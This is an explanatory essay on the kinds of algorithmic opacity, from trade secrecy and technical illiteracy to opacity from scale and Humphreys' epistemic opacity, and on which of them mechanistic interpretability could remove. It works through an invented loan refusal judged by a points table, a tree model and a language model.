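# Kinds of algorithmic opacity and which of them mechanistic interpretability could remove

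## What does it mean to call an automated decision opaque?

An automated decision is opaque to someone when a barrier keeps that person from knowing or understanding some aspect of the system that produced it. Transparency is the absence of such a barrier. Software now estimates whether a borrower will repay, whether an offender will commit another crime and what is wrong with a patient, and people who call such software a "black box" can mean quite different things. A credit bureau may keep its formula secret. An agency may publish code that most of the people it affects cannot read. Or the program may be a neural network, which gets its behaviour from training on examples, so that even the engineers who built it may be unable to explain an answer it gave. Mechanistic interpretability is research into what goes on inside neural networks. How much it could help a person who was refused a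 loan depends on which barrier that person faces.

### Hidden from whom, and by what

*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) defines a computer system, or one aspect of it, as opaque if "there exists some barrier to achieving knowledge or understanding about it". The paper adds that the barrier can lie partly in the system and partly in the person, since an expert may understand a program that a layperson cannot. On this account, opacity involves something hidden, someone who cannot get at it, and a barrier between them. "The algorithm is opaque" names only the first, leaving out who cannot understand the algorithm and what prevents them.

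If a bank's policy lets a clerk see an applicant's credit score but not the applicant, the score is opaque to the applicant but not to the clerk. How the program arrived at the score may be opaque to both, because the policy also keeps this information from the applicant, and the clerk is allowed to look at the program but isn't trained to read it. A law that forced the bank to open its files would give the applicant the score but would not help the clerk understand the program. Mann and colleagues conclude that the best remedy depends on the source of the opacity.

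Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that a computing system is "never opaque in and of itself", only to somebody. His example is a loan-risk program that five kinds of people deal with, each needing to know something different about it. A teller who does not know that the program expects a date of birth with the year first will enter it incorrectly. A back-office employee who sees the output 0.794 cannot decide on the loan without knowing that this means a fairly high risk. A regulator's examiner needs to find out whether the program has learned to link a foreign birthplace with risk. The engineers need to know which internal quantities lie between input and output to change the program's behavior efficiently. The applicant needs to know which factors counted, such as a low income, to use whatever right to an explanation European data protection law confers (lawyers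 dispute how much of one it does).

### A property of the system or of the knower's situation?

*Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, by Facchini and Termine, describes a "received view" in the technical literature that treats opacity as a property of the system alone. On that view, deep neural networks (networks with many layers) are black boxes, while decision trees, written rules and linear formulas are transparent, because of the number and form of their parts. The paper gives two counterexamples. Neuroscientists who model human vision regard deep networks as the *more* transparent kind, because a network shows how an architecture that works somewhat like the brain could perform visual tasks. And a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease will probably find a decision tree just as opaque as a network, since neither reveals the mechanism.

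A defender of the received view could answer that the tree is still perfectly readable, and that only the disease is opaque to the biologist. That is right, but it concedes the main point, which is that whether the tree counts as transparent depends on what somebody is trying to find out.

According to Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, opacity may be a property of an AI system and its operations, or it may be a "relational property" that depends on the means of access an agent has to the system. Greif mostly takes the relational view. Opacity depends partly on the individual, because people differ in what they know about a process and what they want from it, and often no common standard settles which elements of the process are relevant. It also depends on limits that all humans share, since people can take in only so much information, of certain kinds and up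 to a certain complexity. Greif therefore considers even opacity that no human could overcome to be relational, because it reflects the limits of a whole population of knowers.

That second level accounts for the best argument for the received view. Mann and colleagues hold that a deep neural network is objectively more opaque than a system of hand-coded rules, and it would be odd to deny this. They also object that a definition based only on the knower's limits can lead to the wrong remedy, since changing the system is sometimes better than educating the people around it. A relational account is compatible with both points. The number of parts in a system and the way they interact are facts about the system, and given the limits of human cognition, they make it harder for everyone to understand. But the account rules out concluding that a system is transparent just because its engineers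 can inspect it.

Greif also distinguishes two meanings of opacity that are often confused. Someone may be unable to see how a computation works, or how it relates to the world outside it. These problems often occur together, but either can occur alone. Everyone may understand a program's predictions even though its workings are impenetrable, and someone with a full account of the workings may still not know what they represent.

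Opacity is not always a fault. Governments keep some programs secret for good security reasons, as Mann and colleagues note, and well-designed interfaces hide complexity that users would rather not see. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that the literature has not sufficiently explained when, why, and for whom opacity is a problem, and doubts that a single theory could cover every case.

### The parts of a decision system

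Any of several parts of a decision system can be hidden. The *inputs* are the data about one person, such as income, address and debts. *Hand-written rules* are instructions that people chose and wrote down, such as "accept anyone who scores 620 or more". *Code* is the text of the program that makes a computer carry out the rules and everything else the system does. Some systems have only these parts. The OECD's *What is AI?*, an explanation for policymakers, points out that in such systems people supply both the knowledge and the vocabulary that expresses it.

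In machine learning, by contrast, engineers write a *training procedure*, a program that goes through many past cases (old loans, say, and whether the borrowers repaid) and adjusts a set of numbers until the outputs fit those cases well. In a neural network, these numbers are called *weights*. The network passes data through layers of simple connected units called neurons, each weight is the strength of one connection, and training changes the weights when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The *trained model* is what remains when training stops. For present-day neural networks, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the trained weights plus the architecture, which is the plan of how the parts connect. The paper reserves "system" for the model together with everything around it, including the interface for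 inputs and outputs.

Finally, a *run* is a single occasion on which the system takes in one person's file and computes an output. A complete description of the model does not include the run, because the file differs between applicants while the model stays the same.

Zednik observes that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but typically do not choose the final values of the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The code of a neural network may be short and readable, but a reader who understands every line will know how the machine multiplies and adds and almost nothing about why one applicant comes out better than another, because that depends on the weights and the applicants' files.

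Mechanistic interpretability research explains a trained neural network by finding the internal parts and causal steps that produce its outputs. Barez and colleagues count a study as mechanistic only if it examines those internals and intervenes on them to show what causes what. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". They still proceed on the belief that such a description exists for neural networks and that humans could understand it.

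### An invented refusal

In an invented example, a lender accepts applicants who score at least 620. Everyone starts with 500 points, and four inputs add to that. One applicant gets 40 points for income, 30 for the balance on a credit card, 15 for time at the current address and 10 for a payment record that shows one missed payment. The total is 595, so the lender rejects the application.

The file lists a missed payment that never happened. A clean record earns 45 points instead of 10, which would raise the total to 630. The applicant could also have got the loan with the error still in the file by having a lower card balance, which earns 55 points instead of 30 and would raise the total to exactly 620.

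| | File as it stands | Error corrected | Lower card balance, error left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Income | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Card balance | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| Time at address | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Payment record | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| **Total** | **595** | **630** | **620** |
| Result | Refusal | Loan | Loan |

Now suppose that three different lenders could have received this file, and that each would have refused it.

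The *points lender* uses the table above. Its staff chose the points by hand after looking at old loans. The whole method fits on a page, and anyone with the page and the file can redo the sum with a pencil.

The *tree lender* uses several hundred decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions (Is the card balance above 2,000? If so, has the applicant missed a payment?) that ends in a number. A training procedure built these trees from old loans, and the score is the sum of their numbers. Any single tree is easy to read. But the missed payment appears in many of them, and it may count for more when the card balance is high and less when income is high, so no single entry corresponds to the 10 points in the table.

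The *language-model lender* puts the whole file, as text, into a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of writing to predict the next word. A staff member has written an accompanying instruction to give a decision and a short reason. The model has billions of weights, and none of them is labelled "missed payment". The model generates the short reason as part of its output, and that reason may or may not match the computation that led to the refusal.

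Each lender chose its own method, which affects whether it can later use opacity as an excuse. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers control the extent of technical opacity through their choice of algorithm, and that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones. It adds that useful disclosures are often feasible even for a model that nobody can fully explain, and advises against taking claims of technical opacity at face value. If the lender using a language model says its model is too complicated to explain, the applicant can reasonably ask why it did not use a points table.

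### "I don't know why I was refused"

Suppose the applicant writes this sentence to the points lender. It may mean that the applicant has never seen the table or the score, which a one-page letter would fix. But if the letter lists "payment record: 10", the applicant will know the rule and may still not know that the entry behind it is false, because finding out requires looking at the underlying record and some old bank statements. The lender's staff know every line of the table, but they don't know that the payment was made on time either.

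The applicant may be asking what to do next. Paying down the card and correcting the false entry are both good answers. An applicant who is told only "pay down your card and you will qualify" has received true and useful advice, but the false entry may stay in the file for years. Or the applicant may accept all the arithmetic and ask why one missed payment should lower the score by 35 points, when the application fell short by only 25. The table doesn't show whether that deduction is justified. If anything can, it is evidence about how borrowers with one missed payment have behaved.

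The same sentence has another possible meaning when it is sent to the tree lender. The lender could hand over every tree, and its engineers could trace the file through all of them and get the right total, without anyone being able to explain briefly how the total came about. The engineers could also run the file again with a clean payment record. If the refusal became an acceptance, they would know that the record made the difference, but not how the trees turned that change into a different decision.

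If the lender uses a language model, its engineers might also call the decision opaque. They can look up any weight and still not know which of the model's internal steps led to this applicant's refusal. Or they may not have the weights, because the lender rents the model from another company under a contract that denies them access. The applicant may only want to know whether the file mentions a missed payment, which can be checked without examining the model's internals.

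## Is the system secret, unreadable to lay people, or beyond everyone?

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) divides the opacity of machine learning algorithms into three forms. Opacity from secrecy exists when a company or state deliberately withholds a system. Opacity from technical illiteracy remains after disclosure, because most people lack the specialist skill needed to read the system. Opacity from scale affects specialists too, because the algorithm optimises over very many variables at once, which doesn't match the way people reason.

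Burrell separated the three because critics of "black boxes" tended to conflate them, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Publishing source code ends secrecy but doesn't help people who can't read code, and teaching them to program doesn't help with a model that programmers can't understand either. The blog post *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), whose author admits to having conflated the three, renames them intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity. "Intrinsic" is slightly misleading, since this kind of opacity comes from a mismatch between machines and people and so depends on both.

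### What a company can hide

*The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015) describes three ways finance and internet companies keep outsiders from learning their methods. "Real" secrecy is a barrier such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy is a duty of silence, like the one that forbids bank employees to tell friends what a customer has in an account. If secrecy fails, a firm may try obfuscation, such as answering a request for information with 30 million pages so that the investigator wastes time looking for the few that matter. Pasquale calls the result of all three strategies opacity, which he defines as "remediable incomprehensibility".

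Pasquale uses the word "remediable" for a political purpose. He objects to people who treat ignorance of a market or a scoring system as a fact of nature when firms produce that ignorance and trade secrecy law protects it. But under his definition, a system that nobody could ever make comprehensible would not count as opaque. The definition fits secrecy and technical illiteracy, which new laws or better education could reduce. It covers opacity from scale only if someone can find a remedy.

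Companies usually defend secrecy by arguing that competitors would copy a published formula and applicants would game it. Gaming is a limited concern for the points lender, because an applicant who pays down a credit card to gain 25 points really does owe less, which is presumably what the lender wanted to reward. It is a more serious concern if the applicant can move the debt to a card the lender cannot see.

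This form of opacity is deliberate, so people can end it. Legislators can change the secrecy laws, as *What's happening inside the black box?* suggests. Where full publication would make a system less accurate, they can instead appoint auditors to examine it on the public's behalf, an arrangement the post compares to the regulation of medicines.

Pasquale warns that compulsory disclosure can backfire. Financiers have responded to transparency rules by making their transactions more complex, and complexity can prevent understanding as effectively as secrecy. Pasquale wants regulators to limit complexity that brings no substantial gain in efficiency. A lender ordered to publish its points table might likewise replace it with a model that nobody can follow, which would comply with the order but leave applicants no better off.

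### Code that most people cannot read

Programming languages require more exact spelling and grammar than ordinary writing does. Even if every company published its source code, most customers could not read it. This kind of opacity can exist without anyone intending it, and removing it takes a long time. Schools could teach programming, and computer scientists could do more to explain their field to the public. Burrell also suggests training journalists to read technical material and report on it.

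Skilled intermediaries are probably the more realistic remedy for someone who needs a loan this month. The applicant doesn't have to read the code, but a competent person with no stake in the outcome must. *Transparent to whom?* argues that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience, and Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, notes that open-source software produces understanding only if enough people examine it.

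### Two models with every weight on view

Burrell's opacity from scale depends on how a program is built and trained, as well as on its size. Big teams often assemble software from older pieces, and an engineer can take a long time to work out what it does. With machine learning, the training data can also include billions of examples with thousands of recorded properties each, and the resulting rule may work well without resembling any reasoning a person would use. Philosophers of science call a related condition epistemic opacity. Burrell's two demonstrations use models small enough for a reader to inspect every number.

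One example is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Each image is 8 by 8 pixels, so the network receives 64 numbers. It passes them through 25 *hidden nodes*, the units between input and output, and then picks a digit. If every pixel connects to every hidden node, this first stage alone has 1,600 weights.

A person explaining how to tell a 9 from a 4 would probably divide the job into steps, such as looking for a closed loop at the top and then for a straight stroke down the side. Burrell examined the patterns of pixels that the hidden nodes respond to and found that they match no such steps. Training also usually starts from random numbers, so two runs can end with different weights that recognise digits about equally well. Someone who had worked out what a node did in one version might have to start again with the next.

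The other model is a spam filter built much like the points lender's table. It has a list of 1,899 words, each with a weight. The filter adds up the weights of the words that appear in an email and blocks the email if the total is high enough. The main differences from the points table are that the list is longer and that a training procedure set the weights.

Burrell tried the spam filter on the well-known fraud in which a stranger writes from Nigeria about a large sum of money. A human reader recognises the story, but the filter gives the word "Nigeria" a weight of -0.001861, which counts very slightly against the email being spam. It gives "our" a weight of 0.500810, which is about 270 times as large and counts towards spam. The filter blocked the email, but let it through when Burrell removed the mention of money and the word "please".

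Burrell concludes that it would be a mistake to treat the heaviest weights as the filter's reasons, because training fits the weights to the data whether or not they make sense to a person. A short list of the most important words gives people an incomplete understanding at best and false reassurance at worst. For example, the weight for "Nigeria" might be small because few of the training emails contained the word, because honest emails contained it as often as fraudulent ones, or because other words in the same frauds had already taken up the weight, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone.

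One could object that nothing about the filter is opaque. An engineer can list the words in the email, add up their weights and show that the total was too high. Burrell's edit would even have reversed the result. By the standard that makes the points lender easy to understand, this fully explains why the filter blocked the email.

The objection is right about the arithmetic, but the engineer can't explain why "our" should count so heavily as a sign of fraud. Burrell's two examples therefore support different conclusions, although both illustrate opacity from scale. Nobody can say in human terms what the hidden nodes of the digit recogniser do. The exact effect of each weight in the spam filter is visible to everyone, but it is unclear why anyone should accept it as a reason.

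### Eight sources instead of three

Mann and colleagues think Burrell's list is too short. They identify eight sources of opacity and sort them into three groups. Architectural sources lie in the system's structure, analytical sources in what people lack when they try to analyse it, and socio-technical sources in the organisations that build and use it.

| Group | Source | Nearest form in Burrell |
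|---|---|---|
| Architectural | Complexity | Scale |
| Architectural | Foreign representation | Scale |
| Analytical | Missing skills and background knowledge | Technical illiteracy |
| Analytical | Missing tools | None |
| Analytical | Lacking resources | None |
| Socio-technical | Epistemic dependence | None |
| Socio-technical | Lost knowledge | None |
| Socio-technical | Intentional concealment | Secrecy |

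The list splits opacity caused by scale into two kinds. *Complexity* depends on how many parts a system has and how they interact. A *foreign representation* stores information in a way people don't, and sometimes the information itself means nothing to them. Some networks have learned patterns that match a familiar concept such as "tree", so only the format is foreign. Other networks respond to subtle patterns in an image that no human would notice or care about.

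Simplifying the system helps with complexity, as does an explanation that picks out a few relevant facts. A foreign format must instead be translated into human concepts, and foreign content may require people to invent new ones. Burrell's digit recogniser is small by modern standards, so its failure to divide the task into steps a person would recognise looks more like foreign representation than complexity.

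*Lost knowledge* has no counterpart in Burrell's division. Many businesses still run programs in COBOL, a language from the 1950s, but most universities stopped teaching it decades ago and the last generation of COBOL programmers is retiring. Suppose the points lender uses such a program to calculate its scores and has lost the page with the table. Nobody is hiding the rule, and a child could apply it, but without good documentation the lender may be unable to explain its own refusals until someone reconstructs the rule from the old code.

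*Epistemic dependence* arises because no one has all the expertise that a large system requires. Programmers use libraries of code that other people wrote, and they often cannot judge the work of colleagues from other fields. This differs from technical illiteracy, since everyone involved may be an expert in something. Mann and colleagues doubt that anyone can eliminate epistemic dependence in practice. Experts can understand more of the system together than any of them can alone, but outsiders will still have to rely on trustworthy institutions.

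An expert with full access may also lack the *tools* to analyse a system, or the *resources* (computing power, time or money) to use them. These two additions change Burrell's account the most. If experts can't understand a model because nobody has yet built the right tools, it is beyond everyone only for now, and mechanistic interpretability researchers are trying to build those tools. A lack of resources can be harder to fix, because some problems are computationally intractable on any realistic budget.

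Mann and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Lost knowledge, for example, could count as missing skills. To find the source of opacity in a particular case, they suggest asking whether somebody is concealing the system, and then whether the relevant experts can understand it. If the experts can, the problem probably lies in what laypeople lack. If they can't, the remaining candidates include complexity, foreign representation and epistemic dependence. These questions roughly reproduce Burrell's division, which works well as a first sorting. The longer list is more useful for choosing a remedy, although they offer it as a starting point that practitioners have yet to validate.

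### Is inscrutability an excuse?

Kroll objects to the idea that any computer system is beyond understanding. He argues that people who call a system inscrutable focus too much on its machinery and too little on the people who built, chose and deployed it. Those who did so had a purpose and some reason to believe the system would serve it. Outsiders can ask for that reasoning, and if they don't get it, Kroll attributes this to the power that the system's controllers have over the people it affects.

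Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without an explanation of each output. *Intensional* understanding means knowing what the system is for, how its design is supposed to achieve that, and why the designers rejected the alternatives. *Extensional* understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and effects. An examiner of the tree lender could ask who decided what the trees should predict and what evidence convinced the lender that they were good enough. The examiner could also compare the scores with what borrowers later repaid.

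Kroll's main example of the second approach is the news organisation ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a program that scores arrestees' risk of being arrested again. The audit found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Other researchers then showed that this disparity follows mathematically from the local arrest rates by race and the design requirement that a given score should mean the same risk for everyone. Neither the audit nor this explanation required anyone to trace how the program had computed an individual score.

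In a direct reply to Burrell, Kroll grants that complexity can produce inscrutability but calls it a choice, since complex systems in aviation still come with robust guarantees of safety or performance. He would call it malpractice for a company to apply machine learning to data without considering what the result should capture, and he holds the company responsible for any inscrutability that results. For example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes, but clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, so proper validation should lead the lender to reject the model.

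This is a good argument against lenders who use scale as an excuse, since they chose their models and can still disclose what they tested and how often the models are wrong. Developers have less choice in tasks such as reading handwriting or translating speech, where a simple set of rules may perform far worse. For these tasks, the real alternative to an opaque model may be to leave the work to people.

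Kroll's argument is weaker against Burrell's description of learned models. He concedes that these models are generally difficult to understand mechanistically, and that audits can never be guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanism. These concessions are hard to reconcile with the claim in his abstract that people can always examine and explain how a system works. He also admits that it is hard to tell why an advertising system showed someone a particular advertisement, though he attributes this to how companies design such systems.

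An applicant who asks about one refusal is in a similar position. Design documents describe what the lender wanted from the model, and outcome tests measure how it treats groups of borrowers. Kroll thinks governance should concentrate on these matters, and he argues that an individual right to explanation doesn't help people understand particular decisions. He may be right about the best policy for regulators, but neither kind of evidence shows the applicant which of the model's internal steps led from this file to this refusal. Despite Kroll's objection, opacity from scale still limits what people know about some models already in use, but it doesn't prevent them from judging those models or holding their owners responsible.

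Better access to the mechanism would not necessarily produce accountability either. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) criticise the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it. They set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and ask whether opening a black box would ever be sufficient. Kroll similarly argues, about audits, that authorities may have evidence of a problem and do nothing about it.

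### The three forms at the three lenders

All three invented lenders could keep their systems secret, and at the points lender, secrecy is the only one of Burrell's forms of opacity that would matter much. Once that lender publishes its table, there is no code to decipher and the calculation is simple enough for people to understand, though an intermediary might help someone who struggles with arithmetic.

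Disclosure helps less with the lender that uses decision trees. Even if the lender disclosed every tree, nobody could keep in mind all the combinations that determine how much the missed payment counts. The model is opaque because of its scale, although each part is readable. The lender could reduce this opacity by using far fewer trees. An auditor could instead test the existing model's outcomes, for example by changing one entry at a time in a large sample of files.

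The lender that uses the tree model might prefer to send each applicant a list of the three inputs that mattered most. Burrell's warning about the most heavily weighted words in the spam filter applies to this list too. It could correctly rank the payment record first but omit that the missed payment counted for more because the card balance was high.

The lender that uses a language model may keep its own instruction secret while the company that rents out the model withholds the weights. Something similar can happen in government. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* reports that public agencies often buy their AI tools from private vendors, which makes it even harder for the public to find out what the government is doing with systems that lay users already cannot understand.

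If this lender published its instruction, anyone who reads English could understand it, but it would explain little about the refusal. If the vendor also released the weights, most applicants couldn't use them, and specialists would still face opacity from scale. Kroll's questions would remain fair, because the lender can say why it thought a model trained to predict the next word was suitable for judging loans, and what tests it ran before relying on it, without anyone looking inside the model. If it ran no tests, the model's billions of weights would not excuse that failure.

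## What can stay hidden from an expert who has everything?

Suppose the lender that uses a language model gives an expert the code, all the weights, the applicant's file and a record of every number the model computed. Nothing is secret, and the expert can read all of it. Before neural networks became common, philosophers of science were already asking what could still be hidden from such an expert, because scientists who use computer simulations are often in that position. A climate scientist may have helped write a model and still be unable to say how it arrived at its answer.

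### Too many steps to follow

A computer simulation traces how a system changes over time by solving a model's equations, usually approximately and in many small steps. In his book *Extending Ourselves* (2004), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls the path from a simulation's initial state to its final state "epistemically opaque" because most steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Beisbart, *Opacity thought through*, 2021).

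The book connects this with what makes a process transparent. Humphreys argues that people understand how a traditional model gets from its inputs to its outputs because they can break the process into separate steps and find each step acceptable, both alone and in combination with the others. The points lender's table easily meets this condition because the whole process consists of four additions.

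In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) describes a wider problem, which he calls the "anthropocentric predicament". Philosophers had always treated science as something that humans do and humans check. Now scientists rely on computational methods that exceed human abilities, and people must understand and evaluate them anyway. When a large team divides up the work of proving a theorem, each part is familiar to somebody, but Humphreys thinks that no group could in practice reproduce or understand most simulations.

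He also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Someone could have a correct record of everything that happened and still lack the concepts to make sense of it, which is a different difficulty from having too many steps to check.

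### Humphreys' two definitions

Humphreys gives a weak and a strong definition of opacity. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if and only if, at t, X does not know all of the process's epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of them.

Because the expert must know "all" the elements, a single unknown one makes a process opaque in the weak sense. The expert can look up any weight in the language model, but might never be able to know all of them.

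Including an *agent* makes opacity relative to a knower, as in Zednik's account. Humphreys often calls simulations opaque without saying to whom. Beisbart suggests reading such remarks as meaning opaque to a human, or a scientist, of average ability.

Only the weak definition includes a *time*, because an agent's knowledge can change, while Humphreys assumes that the agent's nature does not. A new employee of the points lender may find the scoring opaque on Monday and transparent on Tuesday. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) treats a process as opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot follow the steps from input to output before the decision is due. On that version, if an explanation takes a year to produce, the scoring is still opaque to the lender's staff on the day they have to decide.

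Humphreys says least about the *epistemically relevant elements*. In a footnote, he explains that they depend on the kind of process. He adds that one mathematician may count a step as part of a proof's justification while another finds it too trivial to include. Philosophers also disagree about how much a scientist must know about how an instrument works before trusting what it displays.

The word *impossible* also needs interpreting. It is logically possible for a human to check a trillion sums, so if *impossible* meant logically impossible, hardly anything would be essentially opaque. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, propose a commonsense reading, in which something is impossible if people cannot do it with finite time, space and mental capacity. This fits Humphreys' insistence on what people can do in practice. In a later passage that Durán and Formanek quote, he compares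 giving humans unlimited memory and speed "in principle" with letting them see atoms "in principle".

Suppose the tree lender uses 400 trees, each of which applies six tests to the file, and the language model has seven billion weights and performs one multiplication per weight for each word of input. Suppose also that a person working by hand takes ten seconds per operation.

| Lender | Operations | Time by hand |
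|---|---|---|
| Points | 4 additions | 40 seconds |
| Trees | 2,400 questions and 399 additions | Under 8 hours |
| Language model | 7 billion multiplications for one word | About 2,200 years |

If the relevant elements are single operations, the tree model is not essentially opaque to a patient person, but the language model is.

### Checking every step and still not knowing why

Beisbart finds the definition unclear on this point. Scientists can divide a simulation into a few large elements, such as the state of the climate in each simulated decade. These are plainly relevant, but a scientist can examine the result of each one, so the simulation isn't opaque. If scientists instead divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Either way, Humphreys' conclusion that simulations are opaque doesn't follow.

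Durán and Formanek had already offered a more precise version. They treat the process as an argument that justifies its output, and call it opaque when an agent can't access and survey all the steps. An agent lacks *access* if the computer generates and discards steps faster than anyone can follow. An agent who can see every step may still be unable to *survey* the argument, which means checking all of it in a finite time. The idea of surveying comes from a debate about the four-colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions match. Its proof relied on a computer to check more than a thousand configurations, too many for a mathematician to check by hand.

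Beisbart accepts that this avoids his dilemma, since a person can't check the whole computation by hand however they divide it. But he thinks it reduces opacity to the problem modellers already call *verification*, showing that a program solves its equations correctly. It also leaves out understanding. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. She may know that a variable exceeded 0.8 at one step and 1 at the next without grasping that it exceeded 1 because it had exceeded 0.8. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone differently.

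The lender that uses a language model could hire a million clerks instead of Susan. Working in parallel, they would finish the multiplications for one word in less than a day and might confirm that every one was correct, but none of them would know why the applicant was refused.

Beisbart defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists who have built it and applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Understanding requires being able to reason about variations. In his example, a climate model predicted that sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists who understood that result could work out how it would change if they represented clouds differently, or what they would have to change to get 0.32 metres.

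Scientists can change the program and run it again. Beisbart replies that this takes a lot of computing time and usually teaches them only the direction in which a result will move. One processor needed about four hours to simulate a single month with a simplified version of the climate model. The point about computing time is weak for loans, because a lender can change an applicant's payment record to a clean one and rerun the model in seconds. By Beisbart's standard, credit models may therefore be less opaque than climate models of similar complexity, though the lender would still have to know which variations to try.

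### Are human limits to blame?

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, argues that simulations are opaque when their developers neglect good software engineering, which is meant to manage human error and keep programs maintainable. Such developers build up a "technical debt", and one symptom is that a test can confirm or refute the model only as a whole, without showing which part is at fault. Well-designed software consists of modules, so people can find and correct mistakes in one part at a time.

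Durán and Formanek argue that good engineering itself creates opacity. Programmers hide details that the machine needs to run a program but that would distract someone working on the design, so a competent programmer may not be able to relate the program to what the hardware physically does. They also cite an argument that nobody could test every path through a large program on a human timescale.

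Newman's diagnosis is plausible for simulation code that scientists have patched for decades. It is less useful for a trained network, because tidy modules in the training procedure don't guarantee readable structure in the weights.

Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't arise from an agent's limitations or respond to changes in them, and so can't be explained by them. A program with 300 independent yes-or-no branches might be an example. It has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible paths, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no human or computer could test them all.

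Humphreys' definition classifies this case correctly, since the nature of every possible tester rules out the task. Alvarado's point about explanation still seems right, because describing one agent's weaknesses doesn't explain much if every agent fails. But the example concerns knowledge of everything a program *could* do. A single refusal follows only one path through the program, so the applicant's question may have an answer even when the general question doesn't.

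San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024), accepts Humphreys' definitions but argues that opacity comes in degrees rather than being simply present or absent. One agent may know more about a process than another does, or more today than yesterday. Essential opacity also comes in degrees, but the agent's nature sets a minimum below which the agent cannot reduce it.

His example is a swinging pendulum. If θ is the angle from the vertical, g the strength of gravity and L the pendulum's length, the motion obeys

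d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

Standard methods don't solve this equation, so San Pedro has a computer approximate the answer. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. At 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the two differ by less than 0.2 per cent. A physicist can therefore replace sin θ with θ, and the new equation has an exact solution that fits on one line:

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t),

where θ₀ is the angle at which the pendulum starts. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce the opacity of a simulation and sometimes eliminate it.

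San Pedro counts choosing and simplifying a model as part of simulation in the broad sense, which is his reply to the objection that the physicist has stopped simulating. He takes more seriously the possibility that the expert's judgement is itself opaque, in which case the opacity has only moved. Simplifying can also make a model less accurate. The simple formula is accurate for small swings, but at 1 radian θ is already 19 per cent larger than sin θ. A lender that explains a complicated model with a simpler one takes the same risk, because the simpler one may be wrong for the applicant who asks for the explanation.

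### Trusting what nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek think scientists can have the right to believe a simulation's results even if they can't survey the simulation. They call this view *computational reliabilism*. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine, whose next cup is likely to be good too. Likewise, a scientist may believe a simulation's result if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time.

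The scientist must have grounds for calling the program reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four kinds. Modellers can verify that the program solves its equations and validate its results against measurements. They can test whether different models agree. They can also draw on the history of which techniques have worked and failed, and on expert knowledge, which is the weakest of the four on its own. Durán and Formanek cite a study in which researchers simulated an influenza epidemic in Italy with two quite different models. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the share of the population infected was 5 to 10 per cent larger in one of them. The researchers traced the difference to that model's assumption that people mix evenly.

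These checks may themselves rely on opaque processes. For example, a faulty random-number generator could spoil a simulation that passed its other tests. Durán and Formanek therefore also require evidence that each source is reliable, and admit they can't say where this chain of evidence ends.

This is enough for many scientific purposes. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that astronomers could use opaque machine learning to make images of black holes, provided that other methods give an independent check. However, no single simulation of the gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy satisfies all eleven constraints that astronomers derived from observations, and Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists can't confidently tell which features of a model explain its successes and failures. Reliability tests revealed this problem, but fixing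 it requires some understanding of the models.

Doboszewski and Elder point out that astronomy is a low-stakes case, and that people subject to a decision may have a right to know the reasons for it. Suppose a lender is right about 900 of the 1,000 people it refuses. That record may justify the lender's general confidence in its model, but all 1,000 people receive the same letter, and the 100 it wrongly refused can't tell that their refusal was a mistake. The lender would also struggle to establish that record, because it doesn't see whether people would have repaid loans it never made. And the applicant in the running example couldn't learn from any accuracy figure that the file falsely lists a missed payment.

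### What the numbers inside a network stand for

Humphreys later turned from simulations to neural networks and described *representational opacity*. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reports that the term covers both not knowing how a network builds its internal model and not knowing what that model represents. The computer constructs the details of these representations, which may pick out aspects of the world "to which humans are not accustomed, and perhaps not even able to interpret".

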